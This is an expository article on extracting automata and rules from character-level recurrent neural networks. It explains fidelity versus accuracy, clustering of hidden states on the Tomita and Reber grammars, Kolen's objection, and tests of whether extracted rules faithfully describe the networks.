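# Extracting rules from character-level recurrent neural networks, and testing whether the rules are faithful

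## Character-level recurrent networks, rules and faithfulness

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. In a character-level network, each item is a single character, which may be a letter, space or punctuation mark in a text, or a symbol from a small artificial alphabet such as 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs and hidden state, until its outputs fit a set of example strings. What the network has learned is in the weights and the hidden states they produce, and neither resembles a rule of spelling or grammar.

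Rule extraction is the attempt to derive an explicit description, or readout, from such a network, such as a list of rules, an automaton, a short program, or a table of character patterns with scores. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the work back to the expert systems that Gallant built on neural networks at the end of the 1980s. By the early 1990s, researchers were extracting automata from recurrent networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count those early automata as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and see a similarity to recent searches for circuits in large language models.

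A readout may describe the language correctly but still be wrong about the network, because it leaves out the network's mistakes. It may also reproduce every answer the network gives but misdescribe how the network computes them.

### How a recurrent network processes a string

Suppose the alphabet has $k$ characters. The network receives the character at position $t$ as a one-hot vector $x_t$, a list of $k$ numbers with a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else. In the simplest design, the Elman network, the new hidden state is

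$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants (the bias), and tanh maps each number into the range between −1 and 1. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every position. Since $x_t$ contains a single 1, the product $U x_t$ is one column of $U$, so a given character always contributes the same vector. Earlier characters have an effect only through $W h_{t-1}$.

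A further matrix $V$ and bias $c$ turn the hidden state into logits, $y_t = V h_t + c$, one unnormalised score for each possible next character. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{y_t(i)}}{\sum_j e^{y_t(j)}}$$

Training raises the probability that the network gives to the character that comes next. The usual measure of performance is bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the characters that occurred, where $p$ is the probability the network gave each one. This value is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. Networks trained on artificial grammars often have the simpler task of giving one answer, accept or reject, after the last character.

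The tanh makes the weights hard to read. If a character adds 1 to the sum inside a hidden unit's tanh, the unit's value rises from 0 to 0.76 when the sum was 0, but only from 0.76 to 0.96 when the sum was already 1. The effect of a character therefore depends on what came before it, and after several steps that dependence runs through several nested tanh functions, so no entry of $U$ or $W$ has a fixed meaning such as "this much more likely after an *e*".

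Gated networks add learned gates to this scheme, with values between 0 and 1. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the gates control how much of a separate memory vector the network keeps, how much new information it adds, and how much it passes to the output. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with fewer gates and no separate memory vector. Both retain information over longer stretches of text than an Elman network and involve more multiplication between a character and its eventual effect.

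### Three forms of rule

Researchers have written the rules they found in such networks in three main forms. The first is an automaton transition, which gives the next state for a given state and character. The second is a scored pattern, such as "after *q*, the logit of *u* gains 4". Adding $s$ to one logit multiplies the odds of that character against any other by $e^s$, so a gain of 4 multiplies them by about 55. Obtaining such scores from a nonlinear network is a separate problem. The third form is a line of a program, such as `zeros = zeros + 1 if char == "0" else 0`.

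The automaton in question is usually a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has finitely many states, one of which is the start; each character leads from a state to exactly one next state; and some of the states accept, which means that the automaton accepts a string if it stands in one of them when the string ends. A convenient example is the set of binary strings that contain no three consecutive 0s. Four states are enough:

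| State | Meaning | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no trailing zero | B | A | yes |
| B | one trailing zero | C | A | yes |
| C | two trailing zeros | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 has occurred | D | D | no |

On the string 1001000, the automaton goes from A through A, B, C, A, B and C to D, and rejects. All four states are needed, because for any two of them some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. For example, 00 leads from A to C, which accepts, but from B to D, which rejects. This language is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over 0 and 1 on which researchers have long tested extraction methods. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is one paper that uses them.

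A DFA and a recurrent network both compute a new state from the old state and the current character. But the DFA has only four states, while the hidden state of even a small network can take a practically unlimited number of values, so extracting a DFA from a network requires deciding which hidden states to treat as the same. The oldest method, state clustering, groups nearby hidden states and makes each group one state of an automaton. For networks that predict text, accepting or rejecting a string is not enough, so researchers use weighted automata, which have numbers on their transitions and use them to give a string a score or probability.

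### Accuracy and fidelity

Zhou credits the standard way of grading extracted rules to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It has four criteria. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about the task, and fidelity is how often they agree with the network. Consistency asks whether rules from different training sessions classify the test examples alike, and comprehensibility is a matter of how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has. In Zhou's notation, slightly changed, let $g$ be the correct answer, $f_N$ the network's answer and $f_R$ the readout's, on strings $x$ from a test set $X$:

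$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - P(f_R(x) \neq g(x)), \qquad \text{fidelity} = 1 - P(f_R(x) \neq f_N(x))$$

Fidelity and accuracy conflict wherever the network errs. Suppose a network trained on the no-three-zeros language wrongly accepts 11000. Extracted rules lose accuracy if they also accept the string and lose fidelity if they reject it. Zhou resolves this dilemma by asking what the extraction is for. Someone using the network as a tool to get a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. For the second purpose, rules that do better than the network are a fault because they cannot show how it works.

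The accuracies of a network and its extracted rules only loosely constrain fidelity, which is how often the two agree. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an Elman network to predict the next word category (noun, verb and so on, ten in all) in sentences from a primary-school reader. The network got 69% of the predictions right, and the best automaton they extracted got 60%. The two could have agreed on as much as 91% of the predictions, if the automaton was right only where the network was right and copied the network's errors wherever both were wrong. They could also have agreed on as little as 29%, if their correct predictions overlapped as little as possible and they disagreed everywhere else. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, had already treated fidelity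 separately from accuracy; their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a network and builds a decision tree from its answers.

When the network is almost perfect, by contrast, fidelity and accuracy can hardly differ, and low fidelity has to come from the extraction. Wang and colleagues flipped four labels in the training data to induce errors, trained five kinds of recurrent network, and extracted a DFA from each by clustering. On the no-three-zeros language, every network still scored 0.99 or better. The fidelity of the automata ranged from 0.99 for a GRU and a second-order network, through 0.89 for an LSTM, to 0.69 for a multiplicative-integration network. (Second-order and multiplicative-integration networks both multiply the input and the hidden state together.) If a network is right 99% of the time and an automaton agrees with it 69% of the time, the automaton is wrong on roughly 30% of the strings,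 so most of the error came from the extraction. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the low fidelity to that network's sensitivity to the noisy labels. But fidelity improved for the same network when they allowed more clusters, which fits the extraction reading. The figures come from a single trial, so the ranking of the designs deserves little weight.

### Agreement on which strings?

Fidelity is measured on a set of strings, and the choice of set can change it greatly. Suppose a network has learned the no-three-zeros language perfectly, and the readout is the rule "accept everything". The two agree only on strings without 000, so the readout's fidelity is the share of such strings in the test set.

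An acceptable string of length three or more consists of any acceptable string of the remaining length followed by 1, 10 or 100. The number of acceptable strings of length $n$ is therefore $a_n = a_{n-1} + a_{n-2} + a_{n-3}$, starting from $a_0 = 1$, $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 4$. The table also gives the fidelity of the opposite rule, "reject everything".

| Length | All strings | Without 000 | "Accept everything" | "Reject everything" |
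|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 504 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 223,317 | 21.3% | 78.7% |

Neither rule checks for zeros in a row, yet one appears to describe the network fairly well on short random strings, and the other on long ones. At length 200, only about 6 in 100 million random strings avoid 000, so "reject everything" would pass almost any random test. On a set with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable strings, both rules score 50% at every length. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the string lengths, the sampling method, and the score of a trivial rule on the same set.

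### Behaviour and mechanism

Even perfect agreement leaves open whether the rules are faithful, which is the central question in Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's predictions, and plausible if people find it convincing. An interpretation can easily be one without the other, so they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation or human-provided correct answers. Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse when extracting rules from networks trained on known grammars. A researcher who trained a network on the no-three-zeros language and extracts the four-state automaton above will find the result very convincing because it matches the grammar, but the grammar describes the training data and not necessarily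 the network's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg's scheme includes fidelity through an assumption they find in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Deterministic models that reason in the same way do make the same predictions, so if a readout and a network give different answers to the same string, the readout is wrong about something in the network. But identical predictions don't imply identical reasoning, even in the small example. One network might keep a running count of trailing zeros, while another might store the last two characters and a flag for whether 000 has ever occurred. Both accept exactly the same strings, but the program line with the variable `zeros` describes how only the first network works internally.

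A readout can therefore be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs, including on strings that were not used to build it. It is mechanistically faithful if its parts correspond to what the network computes inside, so that changing a part of the readout predicts the effect of changing the corresponding part of the network. The four-state automaton is behaviourally faithful to both of the imagined networks. Whether it is mechanistically faithful depends on how we interpret it. If we take it to mean only that the network distinguishes these four situations, it is faithful to both. If we also take it to mean that the network distinguishes nothing else, it is not faithful to the network that stores characters, because 01 and 11 leave different traces there even though both lead to state A.

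Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They reason that an interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so some input will always reveal a difference between it and the model. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks or regions of the input. This seems right for networks trained on running text, but it may be too lenient for small grammars. If a network has really learned the language of a four-state automaton, the two can agree on every string, so a single disagreement is informative.

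### Four tests of a readout

In practice researchers check agreement on held-out strings, check agreement on longer strings, search for counterexamples, and intervene on the hidden state.

Held-out strings are strings the researchers did not use to build the readout. If the readout agrees with the network on these strings, it has not merely memorised the network's answers. But if the held-out strings come from the same source as those used to build the readout, a rare kind of string will also be rare in the test.

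Longer strings are a harder test for recurrent networks because small errors in the hidden state can build up from step to step. Wang and colleagues took networks that had learned the Tomita grammars well on short strings and tested them on strings of length 200, half of them acceptable. For strings that a network classified correctly, they looked for a single insertion, deletion or substitution that changed the network's answer but not the correct one. For the no-three-zeros language, they found none in any of the five network designs. For the third Tomita grammar, in which an even run of 0s must follow any odd run of 1s, such an edit existed for about 96% of the acceptable strings they tried on the Elman network. Extracted rules identical to that grammar would have matched the network on short strings but described it badly on long ones.

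A counterexample is a string on which the readout and the network disagree. For the readout "accept everything", the shortest counterexample is 000, and any sensible search finds it at once. Random sampling works badly when disagreements are rare. If they affect one string in a million, a sample of a thousand random strings will miss them 999 times in 1,000. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) made the search for counterexamples part of the extraction itself. Finding a counterexample proves that the readout is wrong somewhere, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is right, unless the search was exhaustive. Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. There are about 2 million binary strings of up to 20 characters, but about 200 trillion strings of length 10 made from 26 letters and a space.

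All three of these tests compare outputs, so they measure only behavioural faithfulness. Intervening on the hidden state can also test whether the automaton's states correspond to something the network uses. For example, after the network reads 100, which the automaton puts in state C, we can replace its hidden state with the one it reaches after 1, which belongs to state A. If the next character is 0, the unaltered network should reject, because it has read 1000. If the states do correspond to something the network uses, the altered network should accept, and should reject only after two further 0s. Swapping two hidden states that the automaton treats as the same, such as those after 1 and 0101, should change no later answer. Both hidden states in each swap come from real strings, so the network never has to work from a hidden state it could not have reached by itself.

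## Clustering the hidden states of networks trained on small grammars

At the end of the 1980s, researchers began clustering the hidden states of recurrent networks to see what the networks had learned, and within a few years they were building automata from the clusters. Most used artificial grammars small enough to draw on a page, so they knew in advance which states to look for.

### Hidden states and the nodes of a grammar

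In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) presented the design now called the Elman network and trained it to predict the next item in a sequence. For one experiment with letters, he put 1,000 consonants (b, d and g) in random order, then replaced every b with *ba*, every d with *dii* and every g with *guuu*. After 200 passes through this sequence, a network with 20 hidden units made small errors on the vowels and large ones on the consonants, whose order was random. But Elman had coded each letter as six features, and the error on the feature that marks consonants stayed low. The network could predict when a consonant was due, though not which one, so its hidden state must have differed between the first *i* of *dii* and the second.

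Elman clustered the hidden states of a larger network instead of this letter network. The larger network had 150 hidden units and had read 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words. He saved the hidden state at each of 27,354 words, averaged the states for each distinct word, and applied hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the most similar vectors until they form a single tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. In a footnote, Elman passes on Tony Plate's warning about the averaging. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their averages would be somewhat alike in any case. Part of the tree may therefore reflect the sentences rather than what the network learned from them.

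Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, clustered individual hidden states, without averaging, and compared the clusters with a known grammar. Reber had devised this grammar in 1967 for psychological experiments on learning. A string starts at node 0 and follows the arrows to node 5:

| Node | Possible letters and where they lead |
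|---|---|
| 0 | T to 1, P to 2 |
| 1 | S to 1, X to 3 |
| 2 | T to 2, V to 4 |
| 3 | X to 2, S to 5 |
| 4 | P to 3, V to 5 |
| 5 | end of string |

TSXS, for example, passes through nodes 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5. Each of the five letters appears twice in the table, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may follow. After a T from node 0, the next letter is S or X, but after a T from node 2, it is T or V.

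The network had three hidden units and was trained on 60,000 random strings from the grammar. Cleeremans and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its output unit was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it. The network classified 70,000 random strings without a mistake. Only 0.3% of them were grammatical, so a network that rejected everything would have been 99.7% accurate, but this one also accepted every one of another 20,000 strings, all grammatical. On strings of more than 100 letters, it predicted exactly the permitted letters at every step.

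The clusters matched the nodes, grouping hidden states by which letters could follow, regardless of the letter the network had just read. Within each cluster, the hidden states formed subgroups according to the path that had led to the node, whereas a DFA keeps no record of its path. At node 5, for example, the hidden states that followed VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate subgroups.

These small differences can matter. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues allowed no string longer than eight letters. Under this limit, V or P could follow TSSXXV, but only V could follow TSSSXXV, because a P would have made the string too long. Both strings lead to node 4 of the unrestricted grammar. A network with 15 hidden units, trained on 21 of the 43 legal strings, learned to make different predictions after the two, which an automaton that treated node 4 as a single state could not have reproduced.

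A network can also fail to separate situations that the grammar distinguishes. Cleeremans and colleagues built a larger grammar in which the last letter of a string depended on the first, and the same small grammar generated the letters between them in either case. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both possible last letters regardless of the first. The first letter was no help in predicting the letters inside the embedded part, and the network had lost it by the end. When Cleeremans and colleagues made the probabilities inside the embedded part depend slightly on the first letter, a network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of trials and wrongly in 11.3%, and gave both letters similar scores in the rest.

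Even on the original grammar, networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same acceptance tests without forming clusters that clearly matched the nodes. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that clusters match the nodes only when the network's resources are severely constrained. Perfect behaviour on the Reber grammar is therefore no evidence that a network's hidden states are organised like the grammar.

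### From hidden states to an automaton

A tree of clusters contains no transitions, so it is not yet an automaton. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the space of hidden states into regions and traced how each character moves the network from one region to another. As an invented example, suppose a network with two hidden units, with values between 0 and 1, has learned the no-three-zeros language. We run it on 20 strings and record the hidden state at the start and after every character.

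The next step is to partition the space. Giles and colleagues used a grid, which cuts the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. With three intervals per unit, the cuts fall at about 0.33 and 0.67 and make nine cells. The recorded hidden states occupy five of the cells, and each occupied cell becomes a provisional state. We then count where each character leads from each of them. All the hidden states and counts in this table are invented:

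| State | Typical hidden state | Reached by, for example | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.10, 0.10) | empty string, 1, 11 | R (20 times) | P (18) | accept |
| Q | (0.12, 0.50) | 01, 1001 | R (11), S (1) | P (7) | accept |
| R | (0.50, 0.12) | 0, 10 | S (15) | Q (13) | accept |
| S | (0.88, 0.14) | 00, 100 | T (8), S (1) | Q (7) | accept |
| T | (0.90, 0.90) | 000, 0001 | T (9) | T (8) | reject |

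In two places the same character leads from one state to two different states, which a DFA does not allow. Both conflicts come from one hidden state, (0.68, 0.20), which the network reached after one trailing zero and which is just inside the cell of state S. Schellhammer and colleagues resolved such conflicts in their word-category automaton by keeping only the most frequent transition. Here, that makes Q lead to R on 0, and S lead to T. Giles and colleagues instead used breadth-first search. They started from the initial hidden state, tried every character, noted which cells the network reached, and repeated this from each new cell until no more appeared. This gives more consistent transitions but takes much longer with a large alphabet.

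The last step is minimisation, which merges states that accept the same continuations. P and Q both accept, both lead to R on 0, and both lead to P on 1, so they become one state. The result is the four-state automaton for the language, with P and Q as its state A, R as B, S as C and T as D.

Extracting the automaton discarded two kinds of information about the network. Minimisation removed the difference between P and Q, which records whether the latest 1 came straight after a 0. The network does store that difference, as the Reber network stored its paths. The majority rule removed the exceptional transitions. Here they were an accident of where the grid line fell, and the network handled the string correctly. But if the hidden state had really drifted so far that the network rejected the string after only one more 0, the exception would also have been rare in the counts, and the majority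 rule would have deleted it too. The automaton would then have described the language correctly but missed the network's error.

Grids become impractical for larger networks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Dividing the range of each of 30 units into two intervals gives more than a billion cells. Later researchers therefore often used k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $K$, and the algorithm places $K$ centres among the recorded hidden states. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The rest of the procedure is the same as with a grid.

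### The Tomita grammars

Tomita proposed his seven grammars in 1982. Because the correct automaton for each is known, researchers can check an extracted automaton against it exactly.

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no three consecutive 0s | 4 |
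| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these runs may be empty) | 5 |

The number of states a grammar needs is a poor guide to its difficulty. Grammar 5 needs no more states than grammar 4, but changing any single character of a string it accepts makes the string invalid. A network that has learned grammar 5 must therefore use every character, whereas one that has learned grammar 4 can ignore everything after the first 000.

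### Clusters, network size and training length

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested k-means extraction on all seven grammars. They used second-order networks, as Giles and colleagues had. In such a network, each weight multiplies the product of one hidden unit and one input:

$$h_{t,i} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_{t-1,j}\, x_{t,k}\Big)$$

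Here $g$ is a sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Because only one input is 1 at a time, each character selects its own weight matrix, much as a character selects a column in a DFA's table. For each grammar, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random initial hidden states, on strings of 3 to 15 characters. They extracted an automaton from each network with every $K$ from 3 to 15, which made 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly.

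On average, 75% of the extractions succeeded. The rate was 100% for grammar 1 and lowest for grammar 3, at 50%. Some failures were inevitable because an automaton for grammar 3 needs five states, so extraction could not succeed with three or four clusters. Those two settings account for 20 of the 130 attempts. For every grammar except 1 and 2, results were poor and varied widely between networks when $K$ was below 8. With too few clusters, k-means merges hidden states from which the next character leads to different states, which creates conflicts like those in the invented example but much more often. With enough clusters, the variation between networks nearly vanished. This suggests that small differences in the initial hidden state do not make extraction unreliable, at least for this design and these grammars.

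Larger networks made extraction easier. On grammar 3, extraction failed for every $K$ when the network had five hidden units, while networks with more than ten allowed a wider choice of $K$. This seems to contradict the Reber experiments, in which spare hidden units spoiled the match between clusters and nodes. A plausible explanation is that Cleeremans and colleagues looked for one cluster per node, whereas Wang and colleagues could split a state among several clusters and then merge them by minimisation. However, the two studies also differed in design and task. Wang and colleagues also found that networks with more than 25 hidden units needed more than eight clusters, as we would expect if larger networks keep more distinctions that are unnecessary for the grammar.

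For grammars 3, 4 and 7, Wang and colleagues extracted automata with six, five and seven states, although the grammars need only five, four and five. They attribute the extra states to the training data, which contained no strings shorter than three characters. The automata were correct on longer strings but wrongly rejected some of the shorter ones. The networks may make the same errors, or extraction may have introduced them. Running the networks on the seven binary strings with fewer than three characters would show which.

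Training length had different effects on different grammars. The table gives accuracies at selected points in training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. (The paper heads these figures "errors", but its discussion makes sense only if they are accuracies.)

| Grammar | Epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
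| 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 750 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Giles, Miller and colleagues reported in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* that extraction can recover a grammar during training as well as after it. Wang and colleagues later argued that extracting a correct automaton is easier than training a perfect network. Their figures support this for grammars 1, 2, 3 and 7, where the correct automaton appeared while the network still misclassified some short strings. On grammar 2, the network scored only 0.91 at that point. For grammars 4, 5 and 6, the correct automaton appeared only once the network classified all the short strings correctly.

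### Extraction from other network designs

In a second study, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to Elman, second-order, multiplicative-integration, LSTM and GRU networks. They gave each design roughly the same number of weights and trained all of them to 100% accuracy on the training strings. They again extracted 130 automata from each design for each grammar.

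They ranked the grammars by a measure they call entropy. If $r_p$ is the share of strings of length $N$ that a grammar accepts, its entropy is

$$H = 1 + \limsup_{N \to \infty} \frac{\log_2\big(r_p(1-r_p)\big)}{N}$$

The entropy is 0 for grammars 1, 2 and 7, which accept only a tiny share of long strings, and 1 for grammars 5 and 6, where the share stays roughly constant. Grammars 3 and 4 fall between these values. For grammar 4, each extra character multiplies the number of accepted strings by about 1.84, so its entropy is $\log_2 1.84$, about 0.88.

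On grammars 2 and 4, every design produced automata with accuracy at or near 100% once $K$ was large enough, and second-order networks needed the fewest clusters. The designs differed much more on grammars 5 and 6, where extraction from Elman, LSTM and GRU networks never produced a correct automaton. Wang and colleagues say in their discussion of accuracy that only second-order networks yielded a perfect automaton for grammar 5, but in their discussion of success rates they say the multiplicative-integration network did too.

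High accuracy also doesn't mean that an extracted automaton is correct. On grammar 2, the automata from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about 10% of them were correct. This grammar rejects almost all long strings, so an automaton with a wrong transition can still classify nearly every test string correctly.

The LSTM and GRU results are the most surprising, since these networks learned their training strings faster than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that gated networks may not place hidden states that belong to the same automaton state close together. K-means, which groups vectors by distance, would then draw the wrong boundaries, even though the gates could still distinguish the states. The paper's notation also suggests that they clustered only the LSTM's hidden state, which would leave out its separate memory vector. This omission cannot fully explain the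 results, because a GRU has no such vector and extraction from it failed too.

Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, had more success with LSTMs, but their test was easier to pass. They trained an LSTM on 200,000 valid strings from the Reber grammar, clustered 5,000 of its hidden states, and measured what percentage of valid strings the extracted automata accepted. It was 70–100% with more than 50 clusters and 85–100% with more than 100. The automata therefore had most of the necessary transitions, but they may also have had wrong ones, since an automaton that accepted every string would have scored 100%. The Reber grammar has only six nodes, yet some automata extracted with more than 50 clusters still rejected valid strings.

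### Automata that outperform their networks

On grammars 3 and 4, an automaton can classify long strings far better than the network it was extracted from, an odd result that Wang and colleagues emphasise. After 70 epochs on grammar 4, the network correctly classified all the short test strings but less than 1% of those of length 200, while the automaton extracted from it made no mistakes. Nearly every random string of that length contains 000, which grammar 4 forbids, so the network must have been accepting almost all the strings it should have rejected.

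The automaton has a perfect score and there are only two possible answers, so it disagrees with the network only on the strings the network gets wrong. Its fidelity therefore equals the network's accuracy, which here is less than 1% on strings of length 200. For the grammar 3 network after 70 epochs, it is 86%.

The difference arises because an automaton's states are exact. Once the four-state automaton reaches state D, it stays there however many characters follow. A network has to reproduce the equivalent of state D from its previous hidden state at every step, and small errors can accumulate until it starts accepting again. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributes the poor performance of trained networks on long strings to this kind of instability. The instability is not inevitable. *Induction of Finite-State Automata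 Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn) reports training second-order networks that correctly recognised strings of any length, and the grammar 5 network in the table made no errors at length 200. When a network does drift, clustering the hidden states from short strings hides the problem, because those states have not yet moved far and each cluster replaces its members with a single fixed state. The resulting automaton therefore follows the grammar on long strings even where the network does not.

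Wang and colleagues see the extracted rules as a practical way to handle sequences that are too long for the network. In Zhou's terms, they are using the network to obtain a good classifier, so the loss of fidelity does not matter. But someone who used the rules to predict what the network would do with a long string would be badly misled.

An incorrect automaton can classify long strings more accurately than the network it was extracted from. Wang and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden units on grammars 3 and 4 until they classified every short test string correctly. The automata extracted from these networks were incorrect, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on the same strings. Because the networks made no errors on those strings, these figures are also the automata's fidelities. As the test strings grew from 20 to 200 characters, the networks made more errors and the automata made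 fewer. But Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions of acceptable and unacceptable strings, so a rule that rejected every string would also have become more accurate with length. Balanced test sets would show how much of the automata's advantage came from their transitions.

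## When clusters of hidden states do not correspond to rules

A clustering algorithm returns clusters for any set of vectors, and the majority rule and minimisation can turn almost any clusters into an automaton. Extracting an automaton is therefore not evidence that the network works like one. Kolen warned in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that automata extracted this way can be illusions.

### Kolen's objection

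Kolen starts from the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two situations are the same state if and only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden states by the distance between them at one moment, and discards where each one lies within its cluster. This does no harm if hidden states in the same cluster lead to the same outputs afterwards.

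Kolen's next premise is that nearby states may not stay close together. In some systems, tiny differences grow exponentially, which is called sensitivity to initial conditions. One of his examples is the rule $x \to 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. After nine steps, 0.300 becomes 0.600 and 0.301 becomes 0.112. If we divide the numbers into thirds, A, B and C, and treat each third as a state, the rule takes numbers in A to A or B, those in B to C or A, and those in C to B or C. Each state therefore has two possible successors, although the rule itself is deterministic. Using smaller equal intervals doesn't solve the problem, because the rule doubles each interval's width, so the result always covers more than one interval.

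Kolen also built a recurrent network with three hidden units that behaves like this. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some of them led to A and others to B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. The network received no input, so different input strings could not have caused this divergence, which the majority rule would hide.

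In the last part of the objection, Kolen argues that the complexity we find in a system comes from how we measure it. Suppose a dot circles at constant speed, and at regular intervals we write *r* if it is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of *r*s and a run of *l*s whose lengths differ by at most one. If we collect these turns from dots moving at many speeds, we get a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. If we divide the circle into three regions instead of two, the same dots give a context-sensitive language, which is more complex still.

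This example is weaker than the argument from divergence. The language comes from a whole collection of dots, whereas a single dot produces at most three different turns. An observer of a trained recogniser also has less freedom, because the network's output already divides the hidden states into accepting and rejecting states.

Like Zhou, Kolen grants that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants a finite automaton and will throw the network away afterwards.

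### Splitting states by their future outputs

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, extract automata by grouping hidden states so that each character sends all members of a group to the same group, as the definition of a state requires. They start with two groups, accepting and rejecting, and split any group whose members a character sends to different groups, repeating this until no group needs splitting. They prove that if the process ends, the automaton matches the network exactly. If it never ends, the network's language is not regular, meaning that no finite automaton recognises it.

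In practice, they had to approximate the hidden states by points on a grid, which forces the process to end. So they ran the process on a 200 × 200 grid and again on a 500 × 500 grid, and compared the sizes of the resulting automata. If the size settles, the network probably behaves like a finite automaton. They used second-order networks with two hidden units and trained them on Tomita's original lists of strings until they classified every string correctly.

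| Tomita grammar | Epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

For grammars 2, 3 and 7, the size of the automaton depends on the grid, as Kolen feared, and the networks for these grammars still had not become regular after 10,000 epochs. For grammar 4, the analysis produced automata with up to 2,564 states after 371 epochs and the correct four-state automaton one epoch later, although the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004.

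The hidden states of the grammar 5 network formed no obvious clusters, yet the method extracted a seven-state automaton from them. A network can therefore behave like a finite automaton even if its hidden states do not look clustered.

Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong evidence but not proof. They also note that Tomita's lists are sparse, and that fuller training sets might have steered the networks towards regular languages. They do not claim that the method is efficient for networks with many hidden units.

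### What a robust network must look like

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs the computation of a DFA must organise its hidden states like the states of the smallest DFA that performs the same computation. This theorem supports extraction. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a textbook section on discrete-time recurrent networks, each DFA state must have its own closed region of hidden states. These regions do not overlap, and each has a nonempty interior (it contains at least a small ball). From any point in a region, the network gives the same answers as the DFA from the corresponding state.

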